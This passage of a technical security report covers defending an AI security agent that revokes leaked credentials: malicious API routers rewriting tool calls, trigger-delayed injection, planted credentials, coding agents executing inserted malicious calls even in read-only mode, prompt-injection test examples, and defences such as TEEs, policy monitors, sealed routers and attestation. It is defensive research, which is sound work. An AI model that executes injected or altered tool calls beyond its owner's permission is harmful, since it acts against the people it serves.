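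The tool server translates the call into a request that the identity service accepts. The server's operator can read the call, change its target, discard it or send it again later. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a hostile tool server can change its tool descriptions and responses at any time, so a company's earlier review may no longer apply. A tool can also do less than its name suggests. For example, a tool called "revoke access" might block new logins but leave the intruder's existing session open. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) lists mismatches between a tool's declared and actual effects among its threats.

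An attacker may also act after the action, while the result is returning to the agent. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes an attacker who intercepts a tool's output and inserts false information while keeping the expected format. If the output falsely reported success, the agent would probably close the incident.

Replaying an old request can undo a successful revocation. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) assumes that an attacker can send forged or replayed requests to the tool server. Suppose an administrator enabled the reporting account last month and the attacker kept a copy of that request. If the server accepts old requests, the attacker can resend the genuine request unchanged after the agent disables the account, which would enable it again.

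TLS prevents the network operator from reading or altering traffic, and normally from replaying it. The operator can still see which systems communicate, and can delay or drop their messages. Dropping the identity service's reply leaves the agent unsure whether the revocation worked. The agent can safely disable an account twice, but repeating a password change may create a second new password and leave some programs with the first.

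Clocks matter because services use them to decide whether a token has expired. A machine's clock may depend on its administrator, the cloud provider or an outside time server. If the clock of a service that checks tokens offline runs 30 minutes slow, the earlier 75-minute exposure window grows to

$$75 + 30 = 105 \text{ minutes}$$

Setting the clock forward makes valid tokens look expired and could lock out the defenders. This does not require access to the token or its signing key.

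In the last step, the identity service disables the account. The service's operator can read the directory, report success without changing anything, enable the account again or issue a token in the agent's name. *The Stochastic Deputy* assumes, as a reasonable starting point, that nobody can forge the identity provider's signature, but the tool server's checks give little protection if someone steals the signing key.

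### What routers did in 2026

Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers. They bought access to 28 through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to the blog post, they opened an account with each router and sent a coding agent's tasks through it. They ran every returned tool call in an isolated environment that recorded network connections, changed files and unexpected processes. A separate analysis agent then classified the suspicious cases.

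The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also planted AWS credentials as bait and watched for anyone using them.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
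| Drained a planted cryptocurrency account | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers injected code. One paid router in 28 is too few to say whether paying makes a difference.

The count of nine is best read as a minimum, because a router with a trigger can behave normally during testing. Of the two routers with triggers, one behaved normally for its first 50 requests, and the other injected code only into sessions that ran without human approval on projects in two programming languages. A company that tested either router with ten harmless requests would have found nothing wrong. The name of a tool for disabling accounts could also serve as a trigger, although Liu and colleagues did not report such a case.

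They also studied how traffic reaches routers its owners never chose. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process). The traffic exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers then set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other services began to use them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent executed tool calls without asking for approval, so an attacker in the researchers' position would have needed no trigger or disguise.

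The study sampled the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two software templates. The study excluded enterprise services, so the 2% figure doesn't estimate the risk from a router that a large company uses under contract.

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 routers offering the leading models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no malicious injection in 3,332 responses to requests for code and setup instructions. This does not contradict the earlier result, because if 2.1% of routers inject code, a random sample of 20 would contain none that do about 65% of the time. The sample was also not random, and the study sent separate requests rather than running agents, so it would have missed any injection triggered only by an agent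 session.

The researchers did find other problems. Four routers returned tool calls in the first round even though the request had disabled tools, but none did in the second. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. These five may have added hidden text to the prompt or counted tokens differently. The researchers don't accuse anyone of malice. A fault in converting between formats could perhaps explain the unwanted tool calls, but a security agent that executed one would still be doing something its owner had forbidden.

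### What agents do with an altered response

A router's tampering matters only if the agent acts on it. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) would do so. They recorded model responses to three real programming tasks, then replayed them through a router that inserted one malicious tool call per run. Because the responses were recorded, ordinary variation in the model's output could not explain a change in the agent's behaviour.

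The researchers wrote 400 malicious calls by hand and tried each on all three tasks, which gave 1,200 runs for each combination of agent and method. The four methods ranged from crudely replacing the response to generating a new one that matched the model's normal style. No agent blocked any of the malicious calls under any method.

Stricter settings made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but only a prompt instruction enforces this, so nothing stopped a call that the router had inserted. Some other settings have a model review risky calls, but those review requests went through the same router, which could tamper with the review too. A security agent that checks its revocations with a second model gains little if both models' responses arrive through one router.

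Fu and colleagues then sent the review requests directly to the provider. These reviews blocked between 39.1% and 64.4% of the malicious calls, depending on the reviewing model and the method of tampering. A list of permitted internet domains and software packages blocked between 30.8% and 44.1%. Both defences also stopped harmless work, and harmless calls sometimes made up more than half of those one reviewing model blocked.

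The agents usually finished their tasks despite the malicious call. In tests of Claude Code with four models, the task success rate fell by 0.91 to 7.28 percentage points, so a user who looked only at the finished work might not notice anything wrong.

The agents' 0% record calls for some caution because the researchers ran each combination of task and malicious call only once. They also left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves each action, so the study doesn't show that human approval fails. However, approval helps only if the screen shows the call that will actually run.

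Luo and colleagues found a similar effect outside programming. On ASB, a set of security tests for general agents, tampering by a router misdirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks while the user's own task still finished. Prompt injection succeeded in 42.6%, probably because it depends on the model following the injected instructions and router tampering doesn't.

None of these studies tested an agent that rotated keys or revoked access, so applying them to the leaked database password is an inference. The same kind of manipulation should work, since a revocation is also a tool call with a name and a target, but the success rate may differ. A security agent with a few narrow tools gives an attacker fewer options than a coding agent that can run any command, and the identity service may reject the altered request. However, a reviewer might miss the manipulation more often, because replacing one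 account name with another in a valid revocation would look far more ordinary than many of the malicious calls in Fu and colleagues' tests, which had nothing to do with the task.

### Who can reach each point

Forough and colleagues distinguish outside attackers, other customers on the same cloud hardware, infrastructure operators and compromised agents. For a revocation, it is more useful to group the people who might interfere according to the access they already have.

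The table below assumes that the company runs the agent, its memory and the tool server on rented cloud machines without a TEE. Other companies run the router, the model and the identity service. The insider works on the security team and can change the agent's settings but does not administer the identity service. The person with physical access can reach the rented machines, and attacks on the hardware may let them do more than the table lists.

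The compromised router has no account at the identity service, but it can still disable accounts there by altering the agent's tool calls.

| Point | Outside attacker | Compromised router | Cloud administrator | Malicious insider | Person with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert feed | Add misleading text | Alter the copy sent to the model | Alter or withhold alerts on arrival | Suppress or replay alerts | Disconnect the agent from the feed |
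| Stored memory | Plant text that the agent saves | Alter the copy sent to the model | Read, edit or restore an old copy | Edit the notes | Copy or remove disks |
| Model service | Mislead the model through its input | Use another model or withhold responses | Block access | Select a weaker model | Cut the connection |
| Router | Break in or obtain its keys | Read, change, withhold or replay everything | Block access | Point the agent to another router | Cut the connection |
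| Agent host | Break in | Send altered tool calls | Control it fully | Change settings or misuse its credential | Copy disks or switch it off |
| Tool server | Send forged or replayed requests, if reachable | Change calls before they arrive | Control it fully | Misuse permitted tools | Copy disks or switch it off |
| Network | Flood it with traffic | Delay messages that pass through the router | Delay or drop messages | Little without network rights | Disconnect cables |
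| Clock | Interfere with unprotected time signals | None | Change the machines' time | Little without administrator rights | Reset the machines' clocks |
| Identity service | Use stolen accounts | Act through altered tool calls | Use the agent's credential | Act through the agent | Use a credential copied from disk |

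## Running the agent in protected hardware

On a rented cloud machine, an administrator can copy the security agent's credential out of memory or change the account name in a tool call before the call leaves the machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can prevent both because the processor blocks the administrator's software from accessing the agent's memory, but the administrator can still switch the machine off.

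### How a TEE keeps the host out

The host's operating system or hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time to a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), but it cannot access what the program keeps there.

The processor encrypts the program's data before writing it to main memory, using a key that the host's software cannot read. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

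Encryption alone would not stop tampering. The hypervisor controls which page (block) of physical memory each of a virtual machine's addresses maps to, so it could restore an encrypted page it copied ten minutes earlier. The agent might then read the account name from its previous task and disable that account instead. SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting whole virtual machines, prevents this with a table that records who owns each page. The processor checks the table and blocks the hypervisor from writing to the virtual machine's private pages.

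The host also can't start the protected code at an arbitrary instruction. If it could, it might skip the check that decides whether the agent may revoke an account. *Building secure distributed applications the DECENT way* (2020) states the usual assumption that a host can reach the code only through interfaces defined by the code's developer.

The host can still influence anything that comes from outside the TEE. *Sanctorum* (2018), which presents a design for the software that manages such protected areas, warns that a protected program cannot simply rely on the operating system's services. The program therefore has to encrypt what it stores and check what it receives.

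### Enclaves, virtual machines and GPUs

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Its size depends mainly on how much a company puts inside the TEE.

| Type | Examples | What it protects | Trusted software | Limits for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process enclave | Intel SGX | Chosen parts of one program | Those parts | Little protected memory, and no cover for a GPU |
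| Confidential virtual machine | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Its operating system and every program with access to the protected data | Few barriers inside the machine |
| Confidential GPU | NVIDIA H100 | Model weights, prompts and results in GPU memory | The GPU's firmware and the software that drives it | Needs a processor TEE beside it |

Forough and colleagues consider SGX best suited to small, sensitive components such as the code that handles credentials. Confidential virtual machines are more practical for a complete agent, because a company can move existing software into one with few changes. These machines don't protect the memory of a GPU, the processor on which large models usually run, so a protected model also needs a confidential GPU. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data that passes between them.

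### Three places to draw the boundary

To protect the revocation of a leaked database password, a company could run the whole agent and its model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or only the parts that check and send the revocation, or only the component that signs it.

When the whole agent runs inside a TEE, the cloud administrator cannot alter the model's output or the tool call on its way to the network. The company also does not have to trust an outside router. But it needs a model it can run itself, or a provider that runs its own model in a TEE, and this may rule out the model it would otherwise choose.

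The loss of speed seems modest. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which GPU protection reduced throughput by 4–8%. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200 when they configured the software well, and 30–40% with standard configurations. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the lower figure. Part of the overhead is fixed for each operation and matters less when the GPU handles many requests together, so an agent working through a single incident may slow down by more than 1–3%.

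*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable gap in throughput between protected and unprotected runs, but the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on. An agent could reach that limit if a break-in set off a hundred alerts at once. Small devices can also run protected agents. Haddadi (2026), in *AgenTEE*, reports less than 5.15% overhead on Arm's version of confidential computing.

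Keeping only part of the model in protected hardware would save money, but Forough and colleagues describe a 2026 attack on one such design. The attack recovered the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model in about six minutes.

The whole-agent design also puts the most code inside the boundary. A flaw in the software that parses alerts could expose the credential stored beside it. The design in *Sharing is caring* (2026) reduces this risk by dividing the work among several TEEs. Components can exchange data only through declared channels, and an outside party can verify the restrictions on those channels, so a faulty component has fewer ways to leak what it processes.

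A smaller TEE could contain just the policy check and the tool client, the program that holds the credential and contacts the identity service. The model and the rest of the agent would run outside it. An administrator could still change the account name before the call reached the policy check, but the check would refuse any name the policy did not permit. After approval, the tool client would send the request over an encrypted connection that begins inside the TEE. This arrangement needs no confidential GPU and works with any model, but a broad policy weakens it. If the policy permits the agent to disable every service account, the administrator can choose any of them.

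The simplest arrangement protects only the signing key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) treats the agent as untrusted and keeps its keys in secure hardware, with a separate key for each outside service. The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't direct a signature to another service. The design has several assurance levels. At level 2, a dedicated security chip or similar hardware protects the keys, but nothing isolates the host's software. Level 3 uses a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, so it is closer to the whole-agent design.

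At level 2, whoever controls the host can't copy the key but can probably request signatures while in control. The authenticator also limits what it signs, which is the main protection against a changed account name. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes commercial signing services, such as Turnkey, that build the policy check into the signing process for this reason. The resulting TEE is only slightly smaller than one with a policy check and tool client.

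Securing a signing key does little to protect the orders database, because a program normally logs in with a password rather than a signature. Code outside the TEE would have to handle both the old password and the new one.

| Manipulation by the host | Whole agent and model inside | Policy check and tool client inside | Signing key only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the credential | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped for the key, but not for passwords |
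| Change the account name | Stopped once the request is inside | Limited to names the policy permits | Not stopped without a signing policy |
| Alter the model's response | Stopped | Limited by the policy | Not stopped without a signing policy |
| Restore old notes | Needs rollback detection | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Edit an unsigned alert | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Pause the agent or cut its connection | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

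For one urgent revocation, protecting only the policy check and tool client probably gives the most protection for the effort, because the company can name the account in advance. Protecting the whole agent makes more sense when it must choose among many accounts, since a policy broad enough to allow that would also let the host choose among them.

### Omega's three levels

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that takes the whole-agent approach. The simplest design would give each agent its own confidential virtual machine, but one took about 18 seconds to start in the paper's tests, and AMD's technology limits a server to about 500 such machines. Omega instead runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, so it has to protect them from each other as well as from the host.

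SEV-SNP can divide a virtual machine into privilege levels and record which pages each level may use. Omega assigns them as follows:

- Level 0, the most powerful, holds a small trusted monitor. It sets the other levels' permissions and records a measurement (a cryptographic hash that identifies code and configuration) of each platform component as it loads.
- Level 1 holds the platform that manages storage, the GPU and outside connections. It also holds the orchestrator, which starts the agents and enforces policy.
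- Level 2 holds the agents and the model service.

Each agent runs in a "trustlet", a sandbox with its own memory and no direct network access. To revoke the service account, the agent must send its tool call to the orchestrator, whose policy monitor extracts the server, function and arguments. If the call satisfies the policy, the monitor forwards it; otherwise the agent receives an error. Even if a planted comment corrupts the agent's reasoning, the agent can't edit the policy or contact the identity service by another route.

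Omega keeps an agent's working memory in the virtual machine's protected memory and writes long-term notes to a log on ordinary storage. It encrypts every entry and adds a number from a trusted counter that only goes up. If the host restores Sunday's copy of the log after the agent recorded an intruder on Monday, the numbers show that the log is out of date. This detects the rollback but doesn't recover Monday's note, so the company still needs another copy.

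Before sending a task, a user can check signed evidence of what is running, a process called remote attestation. Checking everything for every task would be slow. In Bodea and colleagues' tests, the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6 and the task's input and output about 0.2:

$$8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 25.7 \text{ seconds}$$

Omega stores the measurements of parts that haven't changed and combines them with new measurements of the input, the user's policy and the result. A later task with the same agent and model therefore adds roughly 0.2 seconds instead of 25.7. Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to prove that if a user accepts this protocol's evidence, a genuine Omega system computed the result. The proof assumes that the underlying hardware attestation works.

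### A policy for one revocation

Omega's policies list conditions that a tool call must meet. In its notation, a policy for the reporting program's account might look like this:

```
allow_revoke :- endpointIs("identity-service")
              ∧ functionIs("revoke_access")
              ∧ eq(argVal("account"), "sales-reporting")
              ∧ le(numCalls("revoke_access"), 1)
```

The first two conditions specify the server and the function, the third specifies the account, and the last limits the agent to one call. Omega blocks any tool that no rule permits, so the agent could not disable the incident team lead's account or re-enable the reporting account.

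If the last line of the policy misspelled the function's name, the count would presumably stay at zero and the limit would never apply. A sample policy in Bodea and colleagues' paper appears to contain this mistake, with "but_item" instead of "buy_item", although the version they tested evidently worked.

The policy also needs an account name. Omega lets an agent's developer leave blanks in a policy. The user fills them in and submits them with the task over an encrypted connection. The policy is a strong defence if a person on call checks the alert before entering "sales-reporting". But if software copies the name from the alert automatically, anyone who can alter the alert can choose which account the agent may revoke.

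### What Omega's tests measured

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with attacks based on MCPSecBench, a set of security tests for agents that use tools. They inserted malicious instructions into the model's input and gave the agent three servers with simulated tools. They used five scenarios with 20 prompts each and averaged the reported rates over ten runs with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B. An attack succeeded if the agent called a forbidden tool or passed a harmful argument to a permitted one.

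| Attack | Example | Success without policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Email secret keys to an outsider | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated calls | Buy a second guitar | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden resource | Open a file the agent may not read | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Display a user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% |
| Altered plan | Add 1,000 to a payment | 100% | 0%, if a person checks the payment |

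The zeros are less surprising given that the researchers knew the attacks and wrote policies to match them. A policy that allows only one named account will always reject any other. Real work often needs broader permissions, and in Fu and colleagues' tests of coding agents, described earlier, lists of permitted domains and packages blocked fewer than half of the malicious calls.

Blocking the harmful call also doesn't ensure that the agent makes the right one. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts under normal conditions and for 71.2% when the input contained malicious instructions. Switching the policy on raised the latter figure to 81%, because error messages helped the model correct itself. The smallest model tested reached only 27.3%. An attacker who wants the service account to stay active would benefit from any of these failures, even though Omega's attack table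 would count them as successful defences.

The attacks tested the policy monitor against hostile text but not against a hostile host. The prototype also lacked the privilege-level isolation that separates the agents from the monitor, and the evaluation ran without trusted boot. The claim that Omega resists infrastructure-level manipulation therefore rests on the hardware's design and the protocol proof. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) and denial of service from Omega's threat model.

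The performance tests ran agents on shopping, social media and similar web tasks, using a server with an H100 GPU and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Omega was 5–20% faster per turn than separate confidential virtual machines. On average it was 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, which isolate programs but share one operating system. These comparisons exclude the time spent calculating measurements. A policy check took 39.8 milliseconds, compared with about 1.67 seconds for the model to respond.

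The missing isolation would probably add little. Bodea and colleagues timed a switch between privilege levels and its return at about 0.01 milliseconds, and estimated that each call to Omega needs two. An agent makes three calls when it starts and two per turn, so a ten-turn task would add

$$2 \times (3 + 2 \times 10) \times 0.01 = 0.46 \text{ milliseconds}$$

This is an estimate from a separate measurement, however, and a complete system might have other costs.

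### Sealing the router

A company that wants to use a provider's own model can't run that model in the company's TEE, but it can use the router mentioned earlier, which handles messages inside a TEE. Xie and colleagues published this design, called AEGIS, in June 2026.

A small program beside the agent checks which code is running in the router's TEE and sends nothing until the check succeeds. The agent's encrypted connection then ends inside the TEE, where 851 lines of code forward the request to the provider and return the response unchanged. Billing, login and the choice of provider account stay on the untrusted host. The host can pick a provider by name, but the protected code holds the list of permitted addresses, so the host can't send a prompt to its own server.

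Xie and colleagues left most of the router outside the protected hardware so that customers could realistically inspect the code they have to trust. To test this, they planted ten security flaws and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. That is encouraging for a quick review, but one of the two flaws Codex missed was in the destination check, which is among the most important parts of the design.

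In tests, four attacks worked on an ordinary router but failed on AEGIS: rewriting a tool call, replacing a software package with a malicious lookalike, tampering only after a trigger, and searching messages for secrets. Waiting for a trigger did not help on AEGIS because the host had no readable response to alter.

The protected router added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code added 3.7 milliseconds when run as an ordinary program, so the TEE accounted for about 2.0. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds, and a 4 MB request added 183. The delay would be unnoticeable for most security alerts, since the models in these tests took about a second to answer. To separate the router's delay from the provider's, Xie and colleagues measured the 5.7 milliseconds with a local stand-in for the provider and a slightly modified version of the protected code.

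Customers using AEGIS must still trust the hardware, whoever audits the relay code, the public certificate authorities that vouch for the provider's address, and the provider and its model. The host can see the size and timing of messages, which may reveal some of their content, and it can drop requests. The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which rely on AWS's hypervisor for isolation, so it protects customers from the company operating the router but not from AWS.

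Sealing the router also does not protect the agent's host. An administrator of an unprotected host could change the tool call after AEGIS delivered it, or disable the program that checks the router. A security agent in a rented cloud would need to run that program in its own TEE, together with at least the policy check and tool client.

### A protected agent can still be wrong

A fair objection to this approach is that a TEE also protects an agent that has been deceived. If the planted comment misleads the model, the TEE will prevent the host from interfering while the agent wrongly leaves the account active. *AI Identity* (2026) identifies this as a basic limit of both TEEs and audit records, because neither can verify that the agent's intent was legitimate. Haddadi attributes the weakness to the model, which cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted input.

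The objection is correct, but it applies to some failures more than others. A narrow policy can stop a deceived agent from revoking the wrong account, whatever the model believes, but it can't make the agent revoke the right one, because it permits actions without requiring them. A company could catch missed revocations with ordinary code that opens a ticket for a person whenever the agent closes a leaked-password alert without revoking access.

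The model also cannot judge for itself whether it is safe to act. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) points out that a model computes its output the same way inside a TEE and outside one. It learns about its surroundings only from its input, and a hostile host can falsely state there that a TEE is present. Ordinary software or an outside service therefore has to check the evidence and refuse the credential if the check fails.

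### The host can still withhold service

A cloud administrator can delay an access revocation even without being able to alter it, because the hypervisor decides when a confidential virtual machine runs. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) concludes that no trusted execution environment of this kind can guarantee progress if its hypervisor is untrusted. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also warns that an operator can shut down a protected workload or refuse to schedule it.

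For many uses of a TEE this is a tolerable weakness. A company that processes medical records would rather have its analysis stop than have the records leak. An urgent revocation is different because the attacker gains from the delay itself. The 20-minute pause described earlier would lengthen the 75-minute exposure window to

$$75 + 20 = 95 \text{ minutes}$$

even though the agent, the policy and the TEE had all worked as designed. Omega's threat model even includes an operator who delays an agent's scheduling, but its security goals cover secrecy, integrity and accountability rather than timely action.

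Some specialised hardware can guarantee that a protected program will run within a predictable time. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) discusses Aion, which adds this guarantee to the research processor Sancus. However, Sancus is designed for small embedded devices, and cloud servers offer nothing equivalent for a confidential virtual machine.

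Running copies of the service in several places is more practical. *TeeDAO* (2026) spreads a service across different kinds of TEE and proves that valid requests eventually go through if no more than $t$ machines fail and $2t + 1$ others work correctly. Tolerating one failure therefore takes at least four machines. They should also belong to different operators, because a single cloud administrator could otherwise switch off all four, even if they use different kinds of TEE. The guarantee sets no time limit, so a request to secure a stolen account could still go through too late.

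A company could also enforce a deadline from outside the agent's cloud. If the identity service has not disabled the reporting account within five minutes of the alert, a second agent or a person on call would disable it. The alert must reach that backup by a separate route. Otherwise, the host that paused the agent could also block the backup's alert.

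## Proving what is running before releasing a key

A security agent's tool client needs a credential to disable the reporting program's account. A TEE can protect that credential only if the right code receives it. Without a check, a cloud administrator could start an ordinary virtual machine, claim that it was a TEE and collect the credential. Remote attestation lets the company verify the recipient first. The processor signs a report of which code is running in which TEE, and a key service withholds the credential until the report passes.

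### Challenge, report and decision

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual terms. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it as RFC 9334. The attester has to prove what it is running, the verifier checks the attester's evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result. Here, the attester is the TEE that holds the tool client, and the relying party is the key service.

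1. The verifier sends the tool client a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The tool client generates a key pair inside the TEE and passes the nonce and a hash of the public key to the processor.
3. The processor adds the measurement that it took when the code loaded, and signs the report with an attestation key that the tool client cannot read.
4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches an approved value.
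5. The key service applies its key release policy, the rule that says which attested code may obtain or use a key. If the result passes, the service encrypts the credential with the public key from the report, so only the TEE can decrypt it.

The attester can collect the verifier's signed result and show it to several services until it expires. Birkholz and colleagues compare this result to a passport. Alternatively, the relying party can forward the evidence to the verifier, much as an employer sends an applicant's details out for a background check. Both approaches fail if nobody can reach the verifier, so anyone who can block access to it can also delay an urgent revocation.

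The nonce makes a clock unnecessary. This is useful because, as Birkholz and colleagues note, many TEEs have access only to a clock outside the TEE, which the host may control. But a fresh nonce proves only that the processor signed the report recently. The measurement inside may be much older, so their test for freshness adds two intervals and compares the sum with a limit $T$:

$$(t_{\text{checked}} - t_{\text{nonce}}) + (t_{\text{signed}} - t_{\text{measured}}) < T$$

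If the processor measured the tool client at launch 30 days ago, the measurement is 30 days old even if the verifier checks the report two seconds after sending the nonce. An intruder who exploited a flaw in the running program yesterday would not have changed that measurement. Restarting the tool client for each incident would at least ensure that it begins from the approved code.

### Why the report must contain the public key

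The report includes a hash of the tool client's public key so that the verifier can detect a substituted key. Without the hash, the administrator could let the real tool client produce a valid report containing the nonce and the measurement, then forward it with the administrator's own public key. The report would pass verification, and the key service would encrypt the credential to the administrator's key.

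*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) distinguishes replay from relay. In a replay attack, someone presents an old report from the same attester, perhaps one made before an intruder changed its software. A nonce prevents this if the verifier chooses it, but not if the attester does, because the attester can then prepare reports in advance.

In a relay attack, an attacker forwards the challenge to a different, genuine machine and presents that machine's report as their own. *PRA-TLS* (2026) considers a compromised program that relays the challenge to a clean machine running the expected software. The nonce does not prevent this, because the clean machine answers the fresh challenge correctly.

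Relay attacks are a particular problem when a program attests a live connection, for example before an agent sends a prompt to a protected router. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that a valid server identity and valid attestation evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), weak designs put only a nonce into the attestation report, while robust ones include session-specific data such as the server's certificate. With that data included, an attacker needs a private key from inside the TEE or the attestation system, which *TEE Anchor* assumes requires a physical attack to obtain.

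Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, think that assumption is too generous. They analysed seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during setup and found all seven vulnerable to relay attacks if the attacker knows the private key that the TEE generated for the connection. An attacker might be able to guess that key without touching the machine if the random numbers used to generate it were poor. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for instance, could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. The draft does not show that this flaw exposed any real attested connection.

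These claims call for some caution because the same researchers found most of the vulnerabilities they list and are promoting their own remedy. Still, vendors have acknowledged several of the flaws, one of which has a published severity score of 7.5 out of 10. One vendor, Privasys, abandoned the affected method in two of its products in September 2026. The remedy is to attest after the connection opens and include in the report a value derived from the connection's shared secret. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different secrets, so the report from one doesn't match the other. Sardar knows of no attack on this method, though work on a formal proof continues.

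Key release is less exposed to relay attacks than a live connection, because an attacker who relays an attestation report gets only a credential encrypted to someone else's key. But key release also fails if the attacker can guess the private key.

The company should also check whose machine produced the report. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports that an attacker could divert connections to a different server under both Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed standard, which replace the ordinary server certificate with attestation evidence. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar point about office networks, where a manufacturer can vouch that a laptop is healthy but the company may want to admit only the laptops it owns.

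### How AWS and Azure release keys

AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) acts as both verifier and relying party. A company encrypts its agent's credential under a KMS key and can store the encrypted credential anywhere. When the tool client needs the credential, it sends KMS a decryption request with a signed attestation document. KMS checks that the document came from a Nitro Enclave, AWS's isolated environment for sensitive code, or from NitroTPM, which provides attestation for ordinary virtual machines. It then encrypts the response with the public key in the document, so an administrator who intercepts it cannot read the credential.

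The key's policy can limit this to one program. Simplified from AWS's own example, a policy for the tool client would contain:

```
Allow       role/security-agent
Action      kms:Decrypt
Condition   kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384
            equals the hash of the approved tool client
```

The caller therefore needs both the right AWS role and the right code.

Azure uses separate services to verify the TEE and release the key. The TEE sends its evidence to an attestation service, which returns a signed token listing claims about the TEE. The TEE presents the token to Azure Key Vault, which compares the claims with the key's release policy. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* requires the token to include a public key that the TEE owns and protects, and Key Vault uses it to encrypt the released key. The company must protect the key it plans to release with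 a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for storing and using keys. It must also mark that key as exportable and attach the release policy when it creates the key, according to Microsoft.

How much either service protects depends on what the policy checks. The vendors' own examples vary a great deal.

| Example | What the policy checks | What can pass |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, for an enclave | The hash of one image | Only that image |
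| Microsoft, for an SGX enclave | Who signed the enclave | Any version from that signer, unless another condition excludes it |
| Microsoft, for a confidential virtual machine | That it uses AMD SEV-SNP and meets Azure's compliance rules | Any software in a compliant machine |

The SGX example comes from Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing*, and the virtual machine example from its *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*. The last policy does not release the key to everyone, because a caller still needs permission to request it. But an administrator who can install software on a machine with that permission could replace the tool client and still satisfy the policy, so a security agent's policy should identify the code allowed to receive the key.

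Identifying the code that requests a key is harder when several programs share a machine. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the company's version of Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. The processor measures a machine when it launches, before anyone knows which containers will run there, so two different containers on one machine have the same attestation. If the key service relied on the attestation alone, either container could fetch the other's secrets. Confidential AI therefore added an identity for each workload, and a container with the approved image but different start-up arguments receives no key.

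Those arguments matter for the tool client as well. A configuration file probably holds the list of accounts it may disable and the address of the identity service. If the measurement leaves that file out, the administrator can add the incident team lead's account to the list and run the approved code unchanged.

### Releasing a key or lending its use

Once Key Vault has released a key, the TEE has a copy in memory. An intruder who breaks into the TEE can steal the key and use it for as long as other systems accept it. The company can instead keep the key in an HSM that never exports it and let the TEE request operations, such as signing a revocation. The intruder can then request signatures only while in control of the TEE, as with the hardware-held signing keys described earlier.

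Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* describes a proof that a key originated in the HSM and has never left it. A company using the service has to choose whether a key can be exported when it creates the key, because only an exportable key can go to a TEE.

AWS's arrangement falls between these two. The KMS key stays in the service, but the credential it decrypts goes to the TEE.

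| Arrangement | What the TEE receives | What an intruder in the TEE can take | Effect of withdrawing the code's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure key release | The key | The key | No new releases, but existing copies still work |
| AWS attested decryption | The decrypted credential | The credential | No new decryption, but the credential still works |
| Operations in an HSM | Results, such as signatures | Results already obtained | The code can no longer use the key |

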